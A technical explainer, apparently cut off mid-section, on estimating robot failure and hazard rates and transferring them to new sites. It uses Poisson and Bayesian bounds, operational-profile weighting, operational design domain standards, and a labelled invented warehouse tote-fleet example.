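# Transferring measured robot failure rates across sites, tasks and operating conditions

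## What a measured failure rate says, and about which conditions

A robot's failure rate is the number of failures of a stated kind divided by exposure, the amount of operation over which they were counted. Exposure can be measured in hours, picks or attempts. Operators and regulators use failure rates to judge whether a robot is fit for a job, but they usually need the rate for a different setting or task, such as the next warehouse, a different factory cell, a home, or a task that is new to the robot. Transferring a rate means using the original count to estimate the rate in the new setting or task.

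The problem is harder for robots run by a learned policy, a controller trained from data that turns camera images and other inputs into movements. (A generalist policy is a learned policy that carries out many tasks, usually on a written or spoken instruction.) *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a deep neural network learns to imitate human operators from many demonstrations. Such policies remain highly sensitive to the shape, position and look of objects, to lighting and surroundings, and to the phrasing of an instruction, and Agia warns that designers may be unable to foresee the resulting failures. A robot's conditions are the features of place, task, objects, people or software that may change its failure rate. Engineers can list the obvious conditions for a learned policy, but they can't be sure that the list is complete.

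### What to count, and what to divide by

A task failure occurs when a robot does not complete a task it was given, whether or not anyone is in danger. A hazardous event is robot behaviour that could injure someone, such as dropping a load where people walk. The hazard rate is the rate of hazardous events.

A failure rate that combines harmless failures with harmful ones is hard to use. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports on a partly learned Amazon robot that packs items into fabric shelving. Human observers labelled 100,000 attempts in one warehouse. In 9.31% of them the robot failed to insert the item but kept hold of it, so it could try again later. In 3.77% an item fell to the floor, and in 0.24% the robot damaged something. About 14% of attempts were unsuccessful overall, but roughly two thirds of those were harmless retries, so the total would tell someone worried about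 falling items little.

A high success rate also does not imply a low hazard rate. In *SafeStage* (2026), which tested robot policies on tasks with an assigned safety requirement, 70.84% of successful runs violated that requirement. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) monitored seven policies in two simulators for unsafe contact, unstable grasps and similar violations. On the simpler tabletop tasks, policies that succeeded more often had fewer violations, with a correlation of −0.99 between success and violations. On the more complex kitchen tasks, the correlation was +0.66, but this figure is based on only five policies and is not statistically significant. The kitchen result is therefore weak evidence that more capable policies are more dangerous, though it is decent evidence that success cannot be taken as a sign of safety without checking.

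The choice of denominator matters as much as the choice of event. Tommoro Robotics tested its own learned policy and a rival generalist policy, π0.5, in hour-long runs and counted each time a robot needed outside help. In simulation, *Habilis-β* (2026) reports a mean time between interventions of 39.2 seconds for the company's policy and 30.5 seconds for π0.5. The company's policy therefore needed help about 22% less often per hour. But it also worked almost five times as fast, finishing 572.6 tasks an hour against 120.5. It needed about 0.16 interventions per completed task, while π0.5 needed about 0.98, a sixfold difference from the same runs.

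A failure rate per hour will mislead when it is transferred to a site where the robot handles twice as many loads per hour, if each load carries its own chance of a drop. Huang and colleagues instead divide violations by the events that could have led to one, such as grasps begun or objects released. This corrects for how busy a robot is, but not for how hard the work is. On the kitchen tasks, violations per opportunity still rose from about 0.03 on the shortest tasks to about 0.075 on the longest. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that dividing driverless-car crashes by miles fixes the main defect of a raw count, but that any comparison still depends on geography, road type and other operating conditions.

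### From a count to a rate

In this invented example, one learned policy runs a fleet of robots that carry totes (plastic storage bins) around warehouses. The event counted is a tote dropped where people walk. Site A has logged 10,000 robot hours and 4 such events, site E has logged 1,000 hours and none, and three other sites fall between them. A sixth site, F, is about to open.

The standard model for counts like these has two assumptions: the events occur at a constant rate λ, and one event does not make another more or less likely. The number of events x in an exposure t then follows a Poisson distribution:

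P(x) = (λt)ˣ e^(−λt) / x!

The simplest estimate of λ is x/t, which for site A is 4/10,000, or 0.4 per 1,000 hours.

The count of four events could easily have been two or seven, so the estimate needs a statement of uncertainty. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes which rates are plausible before seeing the data. The convenient choice is a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). Multiplying that by the Poisson formula for x events in t hours gives something proportional to λ^(a+x−1) e^(−(b+t)λ). This is another gamma distribution, with shape a + x, rate b + t and mean (a + x)/(b + t). The prior therefore acts like an earlier record of a events in b hours, to which the new events and hours are added.

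Zero events are a special case that is common in safety work. The Poisson probability of seeing no events in t hours at rate λ is e^(−λt). The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this probability equals 0.05, which is λ = ln 20 / t, or about 3/t. Site E ran for 1,000 hours without an event, so its upper bound is about 3 events per 1,000 hours.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% in the classical bound means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of observing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. That claim requires a Bayesian analysis with a prior. With a = 1 and b = 0, which treats all rates as equally plausible beforehand, the Bayesian bound happens to equal the classical one, at 3 per 1,000 hours. Another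 common "uninformative" prior, with a = ½ and b = 0, gives 1.9 for the same site and data. At site A, which had four events, the two priors give 0.92 and 0.85, so the choice of prior matters much less.

Zhao and colleagues object to convenient priors because, when failures are few or absent, assumptions that nobody can justify may drive the conclusion. They instead ask the assessor only for limited beliefs that can be defended, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. They then use whichever prior compatible with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic answer.

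The table shows the whole fleet, using the equal-plausibility prior for the bounds.

| Site | Robot hours | Totes dropped where people walk | Raw rate per 1,000 hours | 95% upper bound per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| B | 6,000 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.97 |
| C | 8,000 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| D | 3,000 | 6 | 2.00 | 3.95 |
| E | 1,000 | 0 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| F | 0 | none yet | unknown | unknown |

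Site E had no drops in 1,000 hours, the best record of any site, but its upper bound on the drop rate is the second highest. If E's true rate were as high as D's raw rate of 2 per 1,000 hours, it would still have had about a 14% chance of recording no drops in that time.

Some of the spread between sites is luck, but probably not all of it. The five sites together had 18 events in 28,000 hours, or 0.64 per 1,000 hours. At that rate, site D would average about 1.9 events over its hours and would have six or more about 1.4% of the time. The evidence is a little weaker than this suggests, because the worst of five sites will tend to have a high rate by chance alone. Still, it is doubtful that a single constant rate applies to the whole fleet.

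Zhao and colleagues assume that the failure rate is constant for a finished vehicle in an unchanging environment. They allow that a major software update or a move to another country may change the rate. To apply this to site F, we need to know how different a warehouse has to be before its failure rate may change too.

### A site's rate is a weighted average

Site A's log contains a clue. Its robots spent 9,000 hours in quiet aisles, with 2 events, and 1,000 hours in crowded aisles, also with 2 events. The rates are 0.22 and 2.0 per 1,000 hours, a ninefold difference. The site's overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by time:

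0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.4

This holds for any division of a site's hours into conditions that do not overlap. If pᵢ is the share of time in condition i and λᵢ is the failure rate in that condition, the site's rate R is

R = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + … + pₖλₖ

The shares make up the mix of conditions, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. If exposure is counted in picks or attempts, they are shares of picks or attempts. The formula only sorts the same events and hours by condition, but it shows that the 0.4 depends on site A's timetable as well as on the robot. It doesn't describe either condition, since it is nearly double the rate in quiet aisles and a fifth of the rate in crowded ones.

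The ninefold ratio is somewhat uncertain because it rests on four events. If crowding made no difference, each event would have had a one-in-ten chance of falling in the crowded hours, and two or more of the four would have fallen there about 5% of the time.

Amazon's shelving robot is a real case with far more data. When the robot inserted or stacked an item in space that was already free, 3.60% of attempts ended in a defect, meaning a dropped item, damage or some other fault that needed correcting. When it first had to sweep other items aside, 9.68% did. About 80% of attempts used space that was already free, so the overall defect rate was 4.83%. With an even split, it would have been about 6.6%. The planning software tries the easy insertions first and turns to sweeping when they run out, so fuller shelves might well increase the share of attempts that need sweeping, without any change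 to the robot.

Researchers at the driverless-car company Waymo use the identity to compare its cars more fairly with human drivers. In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) divided three American counties into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each. They then averaged those rates, weighting each cell by its share of Waymo's miles instead of its share of human miles. In San Francisco, changing only the weights raised the human benchmark by 10% to 47%, depending on crash severity, because Waymo's cars did more of their driving in the places where people crash more. In Los Angeles the change ranged from a 7% fall to a 34% rise.

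The identity needs sensible boxes. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which applies it to workflows of language-model agents, divides the demands on a system so that nothing known beforehand marks one demand in a box as harder than another. It also treats each box's share of demands as uncertain, since the shares usually come from a limited log of past use. Both points apply to warehouses. "Crowded" is a poor box if it mixes aisles with three people and aisles with thirty, and a site that has not yet opened has no log from which to estimate the shares.

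### Three ways a transferred rate goes wrong

Suppose an operator takes the rate from an old site and applies it to a new one. Let pᵢ and λᵢ be the shares and rates at the old site, and qᵢ and μᵢ those at the new site. The error splits into three sums:

new rate − old rate = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)λᵢ + Σ qᵢ(μᵢ − λᵢ) + Σ qⱼμⱼ

The first two sums run over the conditions that occurred at the old site, and the last runs over those that never did.

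The first error comes from a change in the mix of conditions. If robots at a new site spend half their time in crowded aisles, and both of A's rates carry over exactly, the site's failure rate will be 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 2.0, or about 1.1 per 1,000 hours, nearly three times A's. This error is the easiest of the three to correct, because A's data already include the rate for each condition, and only the share of time spent in each needs to be updated.

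The second sum measures changes in the failure rate within a condition. Crowded aisles at the new site may be dimmer, or the totes glossier, so the robot fails more often in a crowded hour there than in one at A. If nobody recorded lighting or tote finish, the two hours look identical in the logs, and no reweighting can correct for the difference. If the operator had recorded them, the same difference would have appeared as a change in the mix of conditions, with more time in dim crowded aisles and less in bright ones. Whether a difference counts as the first error or the second therefore depends partly on what the operator recorded.

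The overall rate can hide this kind of change completely. If the rate in A's crowded aisles doubled to 4.0 while the rate in its quiet aisles fell to zero, the site's overall rate would still be 0.4. Partly for this reason, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), which studies drift in prediction models, splits the average change into a shift in the inputs and a shift in the outcomes given those inputs, and also searches for subgroups in which performance has fallen sharply.

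The third sum covers conditions that the old site never had. Suppose the new site has ramps, and robots spend 5% of their time on them. If the failure rate on ramps is 10 per 1,000 hours, ramps add 0.5 per 1,000 hours to the site's rate, which is more than site A's entire rate. If it is zero, they add nothing. No analysis of site A's 10,000 hours can show which rate is right. Ramps may be within the robot's operational design domain, the stated set of conditions it is designed to operate in, even if no hours have been logged on them. Chen and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. About 0.01% of Waymo's miles fell in cells with no human mileage data, and they left those miles out, which is harmless for so small a share but would not be for 5%.

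Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, make much the same split for prediction models in general. In one example, a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job is right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Three things could explain the drop. Maryland may have more people of the kinds that were already hard to predict in West Virginia, in which case reweighting the old data may be enough. People with the same recorded characteristics may have different chances of being employed in the two states, which calls for new data or for additional variables that explain the difference. Or Maryland may have kinds of people who are rare or absent in West Virginia, in which case someone has to survey them. Grouping rare conditions with absent ones seems right for robots too, because ten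 logged hours on ramps would be scarcely more informative than none.

### What the five sites imply about site F

The fleet's combined rate of 0.64 per 1,000 hours may be a poor estimate for F, because it averages over a mix of sites, with 36% of the hours at A and 4% at E, and F's hours don't come from that mix. The rate looks precise because it is based on 18 events, which give a 90% interval of 0.44 to 0.95 under the Poisson model and the same prior as before. But the raw rates of all five sites lie outside that interval.

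Using the failure rate from the most similar site instead would require knowing what makes sites similar. F could be worse than D, the worst site, so using D's rate could still underestimate F's. Partial pooling, in which the data determine how much each site's estimate depends on the others, also requires a reason to think that F is the same sort of place as the other five.

The data support a conditional conclusion. If A's two rates hold at F, and F has no condition that A lacked, then F's rate lies between 0.22 per 1,000 hours, if the robots never work in crowded aisles, and 2.0, if they always do. Where it falls in that range depends on how much of their time the robots will spend in crowded aisles, which somebody can find out before they start moving totes. The two assumptions are harder to check, and A's log of aisles and hours contains nothing that would settle them.

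## Describing the conditions the evidence covers

Finding out whether site F has a condition that site A lacked requires a list of A's conditions, described in terms that a person or sensor can check at F. Most of the vocabulary for such lists comes from work on driverless cars.

### Designed for, present at the site, and covered by data

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) is in SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering society's reference text on driving automation. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions a driving automation system is designed to work in. These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any road or traffic features that must be present or absent. One of the examples is a vehicle designed to work only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

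Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that this wording leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined. Shakeri starts from a list of attributes, such as road type, speed and whether pedestrians are present. The operational domain is the set of all combinations of values those attributes can take, and an ODD is the part of it that engineers designed one particular system for. Swapping a sensor changes the ODD but not the attributes, so two different robots in one warehouse can have different ODDs written in the same terms.

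ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually cited as ISO 34503, distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the target operational domain, meaning the conditions where a vehicle will work, and the current operational domain, meaning the conditions around it at a given moment. ISO warns that no practical ODD will list everything that occurs in a target domain. Where conditions at the site fall outside the ODD, the operator needs other measures to reduce the risk. In *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues extend the idea from cars to autonomous systems in general. They also think it unrealistic to assume that a system will always stay within its intended domain.

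These terms describe designs and places. To describe the evidence for a failure rate, we also need the covered domain, which is the part of the ODD with enough data to support a rate. The amount of data needed depends on the decision. Site A recorded 2 drops in 1,000 crowded hours, which gives a 95% upper bound of 6.3 drops per 1,000 hours under the equal-plausibility prior. That bound might be low enough for an operator who can accept 10 per 1,000 hours, but not for one who must show fewer than 1.

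Suppose a surveyor at site F finds a ramp with a 5% slope and a loading bay in full sunlight. The robot's ODD allows slopes up to 7% but only indoor light. The bay is outside the ODD, so the robots should stay out of it. The ramp is inside the ODD, but it is outside the covered domain if no robot in the fleet has ever worked on a ramp.

### Limits that someone can check

ISO sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions (which include network connectivity) and dynamic elements such as traffic. Much of the detail concerns roundabouts and bus lanes, but the drafting rules carry over to robots quite well. The writer of an ODD must give an objective measurement for each attribute. A broad entry includes everything beneath it. An ODD that allows rain allows all rain, so a vehicle that can handle only light rain needs an explicit limit, which in ISO's example is 2.5 mm per hour. A named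 zone includes everything inside it that the writer doesn't exclude. In a robot's ODD, "the warehouse floor" would include the cold store and the wet patch by the door.

Limits can depend on each other. ISO's example is a vehicle that may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. A limit can also include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. SAE International doesn't treat every brief change as an exit from the operational design domain. A car that needs visible lane lines may continue over a short stretch where they have faded. Sites may count these brief excursions differently when they calculate failure rates. If one site counts the failures that occur during excursions but leaves out the time, and another leaves out both, their rates will differ even if their robots behave identically.

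Shakeri writes each entry as an attribute, a comparison and a value, such as "speed < 60 km/h". A computer can then check whether the entry is true for any time and place, and an analyst can sort old logs into hours inside and outside the domain.

ISO's scope excludes requirements for monitoring the attributes, but a later clause requires that the vehicle or its dispatcher be able to compare the ODD with current conditions. The limits must therefore refer to something observable, though the standard doesn't specify how accurately it must be observed. That accuracy matters directly for runtime monitors, which check conditions while a robot works. Estimating a rate is less demanding because a record made afterwards is often good enough. If the inventory system holds the weight of every tote, an analyst can sort last month's hours by load even though no robot weighed anything.

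### What the robot test standard records

ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Documenting Environmental Conditions* (2025), or F3218-25, is closer to warehouse work. It is a guide to recording the conditions of robot tests so that others can repeat the tests and compare results. Its scope now includes robot arms and other automatic machines. The edition it replaced, ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Documenting Environmental Conditions for Utilization with A-UGV Test Methods* (2019), covered only automatic and autonomous ground vehicles.

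The 2025 edition has eight categories: lighting, emissions from external sensors, temperature, humidity, electrical interference, air quality, ground surface and boundaries. The boundaries include glass walls, wire mesh, the drop at the edge of a loading dock, tape on the floor, and "virtual walls" that exist only on the robot's map. Several ground conditions have graded levels:

| Floor slope | Variation in floor height over 3 metres |
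|---|---|
| Level 1: 0–3% (a nominally flat floor) | Flat: up to 6 mm |
| Level 2: 4–7% (a ramp inside a factory) | Moderately flat: more than 6 and up to 12 mm |
| Level 3: 8–10% (a yard ramp) | Non-flat: more than 12 and up to 51 mm |
| Level 4: 11–15% (a steep road) | Outdoor: more than 51 mm |
| Level 5: 16% and above | |

When conditions change during a test, or differ from one area to another, ASTM International asks testers to fill in a separate form for each set of conditions. If they also record the hours and failures for each form, each one can serve as a box in the weighted average.

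The levels are sensible for wheels and motors but can be too broad for cameras. The 2019 edition puts all light between 100 and 1,000 lux in one level, with an office as the example. Two warehouses at 120 and 900 lux would fall in the same level, although one is more than seven times as bright. For a learned policy, it would be better to record the lux reading as well as the level.

### What a learned policy adds to the list

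ASTM International's eight categories describe the robot's surroundings, but a learned policy's failure rate can also depend on the wording of an instruction, the objects, the people nearby, the camera positions, the network and the policy version.

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, give the fullest list for instructions, objects and cameras. They start from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and ask whether a change alters what the robot sees, the instruction it receives, or the movement it has to make. Combinations of these three effects give seven categories, which they divide into 22 kinds of change. The list shares little with ASTM International's beyond lighting, temperature and surface friction. Its additions include synonyms and typing errors in the instruction, the colour and shape of objects, clutter,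 the height of the work surface, and a new gripper.

Gao and colleagues tested three open-source generalist policies on four base tasks and 55 altered versions of them, with five trials of each policy in each condition. The policies performed poorly under most kinds of change. They usually did better when only the appearance of the scene changed than when the task required a different movement, but changes of camera viewpoint were an exception. A version of one policy, OpenVLA, trained on a much larger collection of robot data averaged 48% success on changes that affected both appearance and movement, against 22% for the original, but it was not significantly better on changes of viewpoint. Mounting the camera on a different bracket at a new site may therefore change a condition that affects performance, even if the building is identical.

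The description of test conditions needs detailed entries for instructions if people can phrase requests however they like. Gao and colleagues think instructions matter less when another program issues commands from a limited set, as warehouse software could.

Many properties of objects are easy to quantify. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a method for finding a policy's failures before deployment, describes pick-and-place work with eight parameters, including friction coefficients from 0.05 to 1.2, masses from 50 g to 2 kg, sizes from 2 to 12 cm, and up to five obstacles. Gao and colleagues class friction and mass among the hidden properties, which change how a robot should move without changing what its camera shows, so an operator who relies on images alone will miss them.

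The description should also include the purpose of the work and the people around the robot. McDermid and colleagues point out that a humanoid robot in a retirement home may be physically the same as one in a factory, but its hazards are quite different. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* that farm machines do field work as well as drive, so a domain written for driving leaves out part of the job. For a robot carrying totes, the description should include the number of people nearby. Whether they are trained staff or visitors may also matter, because visitors may be more likely to step in front of the robot.

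The 2019 ASTM edition mentions wireless networks only as something that radio interference can degrade. If a policy runs on a remote computer, network delay could affect the robot's movements and should have its own limit. Every log entry should include the policy version, because an update may change the failure rate in all the other conditions at once.

### Ando's site envelope and evidence card

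Ando, in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, proposes replacing the ODD with a broader concept called a site envelope. It has spatial, operational and cognitive limits, all of which must hold at each moment. Spatial limits include layout, lighting and obstacles. Operational limits include workflow rules, network quality and connections to other software. Cognitive limits concern what the policy can interpret, such as whether it can distinguish a prohibited item from an ordinary one. For example, a hospital delivery robot may be inside its mapped area but outside its envelope if the lifts are overloaded or the staff have changed their routine.

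Ando also proposes that robotics papers include a deployment-evidence card. The card would list the robot, the site, the duration of the evaluation, the number of trials, the human interventions, the response delays, the update status and the known exclusions from the envelope. Researchers would write "not measured" for anything they did not measure. This would help anyone trying to transfer a rate, because if a report doesn't mention lighting, the reader can't tell whether it was constant, varied harmlessly or was never checked.

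The card would also need to list the exposure and failures in each condition so that a reader could recalculate the failure rate for a new mix of conditions.

The proposal comes without new data, and Ando acknowledges that the framework has no large-scale validation. Cognitive limits are the weakest part, because a policy may be overconfident outside its competence and so give no sign that it has crossed a limit. Ando suggests a fair test, which is to record these measures at the start of a pilot and see whether they predict how often people later have to intervene, adjusted for exposure; if they don't, the measures need to change.

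### A domain for the tote fleet

The table gives a possible ODD for the tote-carrying robots. Its limits and log ranges are invented, like the rest of the fleet's data. The last column shows how much of each range the five sites' 28,000 hours cover.

| Condition | Limit in the ODD | Sensor or record | Range in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor slope | 0–7% | Site survey; tilt sensor | 0–3% |
| Floor flatness | Up to 12 mm variation over 3 m | Site survey | Up to 9 mm |
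| Light at the tote | 100–1,000 lux | Light meter on the robot | 150–800 lux |
| People within 10 m | 0–12, with 3 or more counted as crowded | Laser scanner | 0–12 |
| Who may enter the aisles | Trained staff | Door badge records | Trained staff |
| Robot speed | Up to 1.5 m/s in quiet aisles and 0.8 m/s in crowded ones | Wheel sensors | Full range |
| Loaded tote | Up to 15 kg | Inventory record; force sensor | 1–12 kg |
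| Tote surface | Approved matt models | Tote barcode | Two matt models |
| Instruction | Twelve fixed commands | Command log | All twelve |
| Camera position | Within 5 mm and 1° of the calibrated position | Check at each shift | Within the limit |
| Network delay | Under 200 ms for 99% of messages | Network log | Within the limit |
| Policy version | Release 1 | Version number in each log entry | Release 1 |

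The robots count people with a laser scanner because the count should not depend on the policy's cameras. If it did, a policy that failed to detect a person might drop a tote nearby and also record the aisle as quiet. The speed limit depends on crowding, so the drop rate in A's crowded aisles applies to robots moving at no more than 0.8 m/s. A site that allowed higher speeds around people would be outside the ODD, and that rate would not apply there.

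A table that gives a separate range for each condition can also make the evidence look broader than it is. Suppose all the hours below 200 lux came from night shifts, when the aisles were quiet. The logs would include both dim light and crowds, but no robot would have worked in a dim, crowded aisle.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, address this problem by building the domain directly from logged combinations. They reject a common shortcut, the convex hull, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data points. It can enclose combinations that lie outside the true domain. In their method, each logged point xᵢ instead has a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions combine as

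α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

so a new condition that scores 0.5 against each of two logged points, and close to 0 against the rest, gets about 0.75. A condition counts as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using logged points that they held back, so that it excludes no more than a chosen share of genuine operating conditions. If a condition known to be outside the domain scores too highly, the method narrows the functions of nearby points until it no longer does.

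The resulting region would correctly exclude dim, crowded aisles if the functions were narrow enough. However, a condition inside the region may still have too little data to support a failure rate, because Christensen and colleagues merge near-identical records and the number of visits does not affect the region's shape. One hour on a ramp would extend the region about as far as a thousand hours would. Their method also assumes continuous measurements, which suits slope and light better than tote models or commands. An operator could use it to find combinations of conditions that the robots have never encountered, and then check how many hours and events were recorded for the rest.

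### How finely to divide the conditions

ISO leaves the level of detail to whoever writes the operational design domain (ODD), and Shakeri notes that some standards might include the type of asphalt while others would omit it. For failure rates, either too much or too little detail causes problems. For example, a single box for site A would hide the ninefold difference in failure rate between quiet and crowded aisles.

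Dividing the conditions very finely leaves very little data in each combination. Splitting eight of the conditions in the table into three levels each gives 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. If the robots spread their time evenly, the fleet's 28,000 hours would come to about 4.3 hours per combination. At least 6,543 of the combinations would have no drops, because there were only 18 drops in total. The upper bound for a combination with no drops in 4.3 hours is about 700 per 1,000 hours, roughly a thousand times the fleet's combined rate.

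Dividing the data by even one more condition makes the estimates noticeably less precise. If A's crowded hours were split evenly into bright and dim, with one drop in each half, the upper bound for each half would be 9.5 drops per 1,000 hours instead of 6.3. Gao and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they chose to test more conditions with fewer trials in each. They ran five trials per condition, so a policy that never failed in one condition could still have a true failure rate there of up to 45%, at the usual 95% confidence.

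Splitting conditions into two categories is worthwhile when the failure rate plausibly differs between them and the sites spend different shares of time in each. If every site has the same mix of bright and dim hours, splitting by light makes each estimate less certain without changing the transferred rate. Gao and colleagues give some indication of which kinds of change might belong in the same category. Policies that did well on one purely visual change tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.84. For changes that affected only the instruction, the average was −0.07, so a single "wording" category would probably combine dissimilar conditions. These figures come from few policies, and they compare policies with one another, so they can't show that two conditions have the same failure rate.

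It is safer to record conditions in detail and choose the categories later. An analyst can group lux readings into broad bands at any time, but can't recover the readings from a ticked box labelled "normal lighting".

### Categories the policy may not share

Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, doubt that a list like this describes the right things. People define an ODD in terms they understand, such as fog or rain, but a neural network works on arrays of numbers and may have trouble with conditions those terms don't describe. In one of the paper's examples, an image classifier labelled street art on a building as a bus. In another, an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, lost track of the person's path, and was involved in a fatal collision. Ryan and McDermid expect that refining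 the list or testing more unusual cases will fill a few gaps at best and may create false confidence. Agia similarly warns that a change people can hardly see may take a robot's policy outside the conditions in which its training data support reliable behaviour.

The objection doesn't invalidate the rates measured at the original site, since the weighted average holds even if the boxes don't reflect anything that affects the policy's behavior. But the rates can mislead when somebody uses them at another site. Suppose a reflective vest was in view for 250 of A's 1,000 crowded hours, and both drops in crowded aisles happened during those 250 hours. The rate would be 8 per 1,000 hours with a vest in view and zero without. If the pattern is real and everyone at site F wears a vest, the drop rate in F's crowded aisles will be four times the rate in A's. Staff at A would have had little reason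 to record vests. Even if they had recorded them, the pattern would be weak evidence, because both drops would fall in those hours by chance one time in sixteen.

Ryan and McDermid propose probing the trained model to find its boundaries. Engineers would still begin with a human ODD when designing the system. They would then query the model to find where it fails, translate the results into terms a safety analyst can use, and look for ways to reduce the risk. They would retrain the model only if a gap was severe and no other remedy dealt with it better. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this is. The translation is a substantial challenge, and retraining may move the boundaries, so engineers would have to repeat the work for each new version of the policy.

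If probing works, it would add to the written list but could hardly replace it, because a surveyor can measure slopes and light at site F before any robot arrives but can't measure a boundary expressed in a network's internal numbers. In the meantime, operators can keep the camera images from every failure and from a random sample of ordinary hours. If someone later suspects that reflective vests contribute to failures, they can count the vests in those images.

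## Estimating the rate by condition and recalculating it for a new mix

Site A's logs give its failure rate in each condition, and site F's floor plan and timetable give at least an estimate of the share of time F's robots will spend in each. Combining them takes only simple arithmetic. Most of the difficulty comes from small counts and from conditions that are absent from A or its logs.

### Counting and regression

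Sorting A's hours and drops into categories and dividing drops by hours gave rates of 0.22 drops per 1,000 hours in quiet aisles and 2.0 in crowded ones, each based on two drops. This method assumes nothing about how conditions combine, but the number of events per category soon becomes too small as categories are added.

Regression makes a few events go further by assuming a pattern. For events counted over hours, the usual choice is Poisson regression, which treats the logarithm of the rate as a sum:

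log λ = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …

Each z describes a condition; z₁, for example, could be 1 in a crowded aisle and 0 in a quiet one. The expected number of events is λ times the hours. With crowding as the only condition, the regression reproduces the counted rates. The quiet-aisle rate, e^β₀, is 0.22 per 1,000 hours, and the ratio of the crowded rate to the quiet rate, e^β₁, is 9. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/2 + 1/2) = 1, so a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 64. For events counted over attempts, logistic regression serves the same purpose, with the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p) on the left side of the equation.

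Eight conditions with three levels each have 6,561 combinations. A regression can describe them with only 17 coefficients, though that is still too many to estimate reliably from the fleet's 18 drops. To use so few, the analyst assumes that the effects multiply, so if dim light doubles the rate in quiet aisles, it must also double it in crowded ones. The regression will produce a rate for dim, crowded aisles even if no robot has ever worked in one.

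This assumption can be wrong. *ROBOGATE* fitted a logistic regression to simulated pick-and-place trials of a scripted controller and included a term for the interaction between friction and mass. According to the fitted equation, half of attempts fail at a friction coefficient of (1.469 + 0.419m)/(3.691 − 1.400m), where m is the object's mass in kilograms. This threshold rises from 0.56 at 0.5 kg to 0.82 at 1 kg and 1.32 at 1.5 kg. The last value is above the highest friction tested. Without the interaction term, the threshold would rise by the same amount with each extra half kilogram.

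The effect of a condition may also not follow a straight line. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) tested generalist policies in simulated offices and kitchens with varying numbers of obstacles. The share of trials with a collision roughly tripled from zero to six obstacles, then rose only mildly from six to fifteen. For the tote fleet, going from no people to three might likewise affect the rate more than going from three to twelve.

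Putting a site's average conditions into the formula can also give the wrong rate. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, fits a Poisson regression to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four American cities. Several of its conditions are shares, such as the proportion of operating hours in rain or fog. Using shares is practical for someone who has only city totals, but a formula in which the logarithm of the rate is linear in a share does not give the weighted average of the rates in each condition. If such a formula matched A's rates at both extremes, it would predict 0.67 drops per 1,000 hours (0.22 × √9) at a half-crowded site, while the weighted average is 1.1. An analyst with hourly logs should predict the rate in each condition, then average the rates, weighted by hours.

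### Letting a model choose the next trial

Logs contain only the conditions that occurred, but in a test area the operator can choose them. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, studied how to choose test conditions well when every trial takes time on a real robot. They fine-tuned π0, a generalist policy, for three tabletop tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot and putting a block inside.

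They varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the table's height (1, 2 or 3 inches above a reference level) and the scene camera's position (behind, to the right, or in between). They left out positions that the arm couldn't reach or that the objects in the third task ruled out, and ran every remaining combination once. This took 804 trials for each of the first two tasks and 723 for the third, a total of 2,331. At about a minute each, the trials took roughly 39 hours. They scored each trial for progress, with a maximum of 2, 3 or 6 points depending on the task.

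With the full results in hand, Liao and colleagues could replay cheaper testing plans and see how close each came. Every plan had a budget of 100 trials. An active plan worked as follows:

1. Pick 30 combinations at random and look up their scores.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the score of every untested combination, with a measure of its uncertainty.
3. Use a rule to pick the most informative combination, and look up its score.
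4. Refit the model and repeat until the budget runs out.

The simplest rule is to test the combination with the most uncertain prediction. Bayesian active learning by disagreement, which performed best overall, compares predictions from several plausible versions of the model. It picks a combination where each version's prediction is confident but the predictions differ, because a trial there will show that some versions are wrong. It avoids combinations where every version predicts a noisy result, since one more trial would do little to show which versions are wrong. This rule worked best with an ensemble of four small neural networks.

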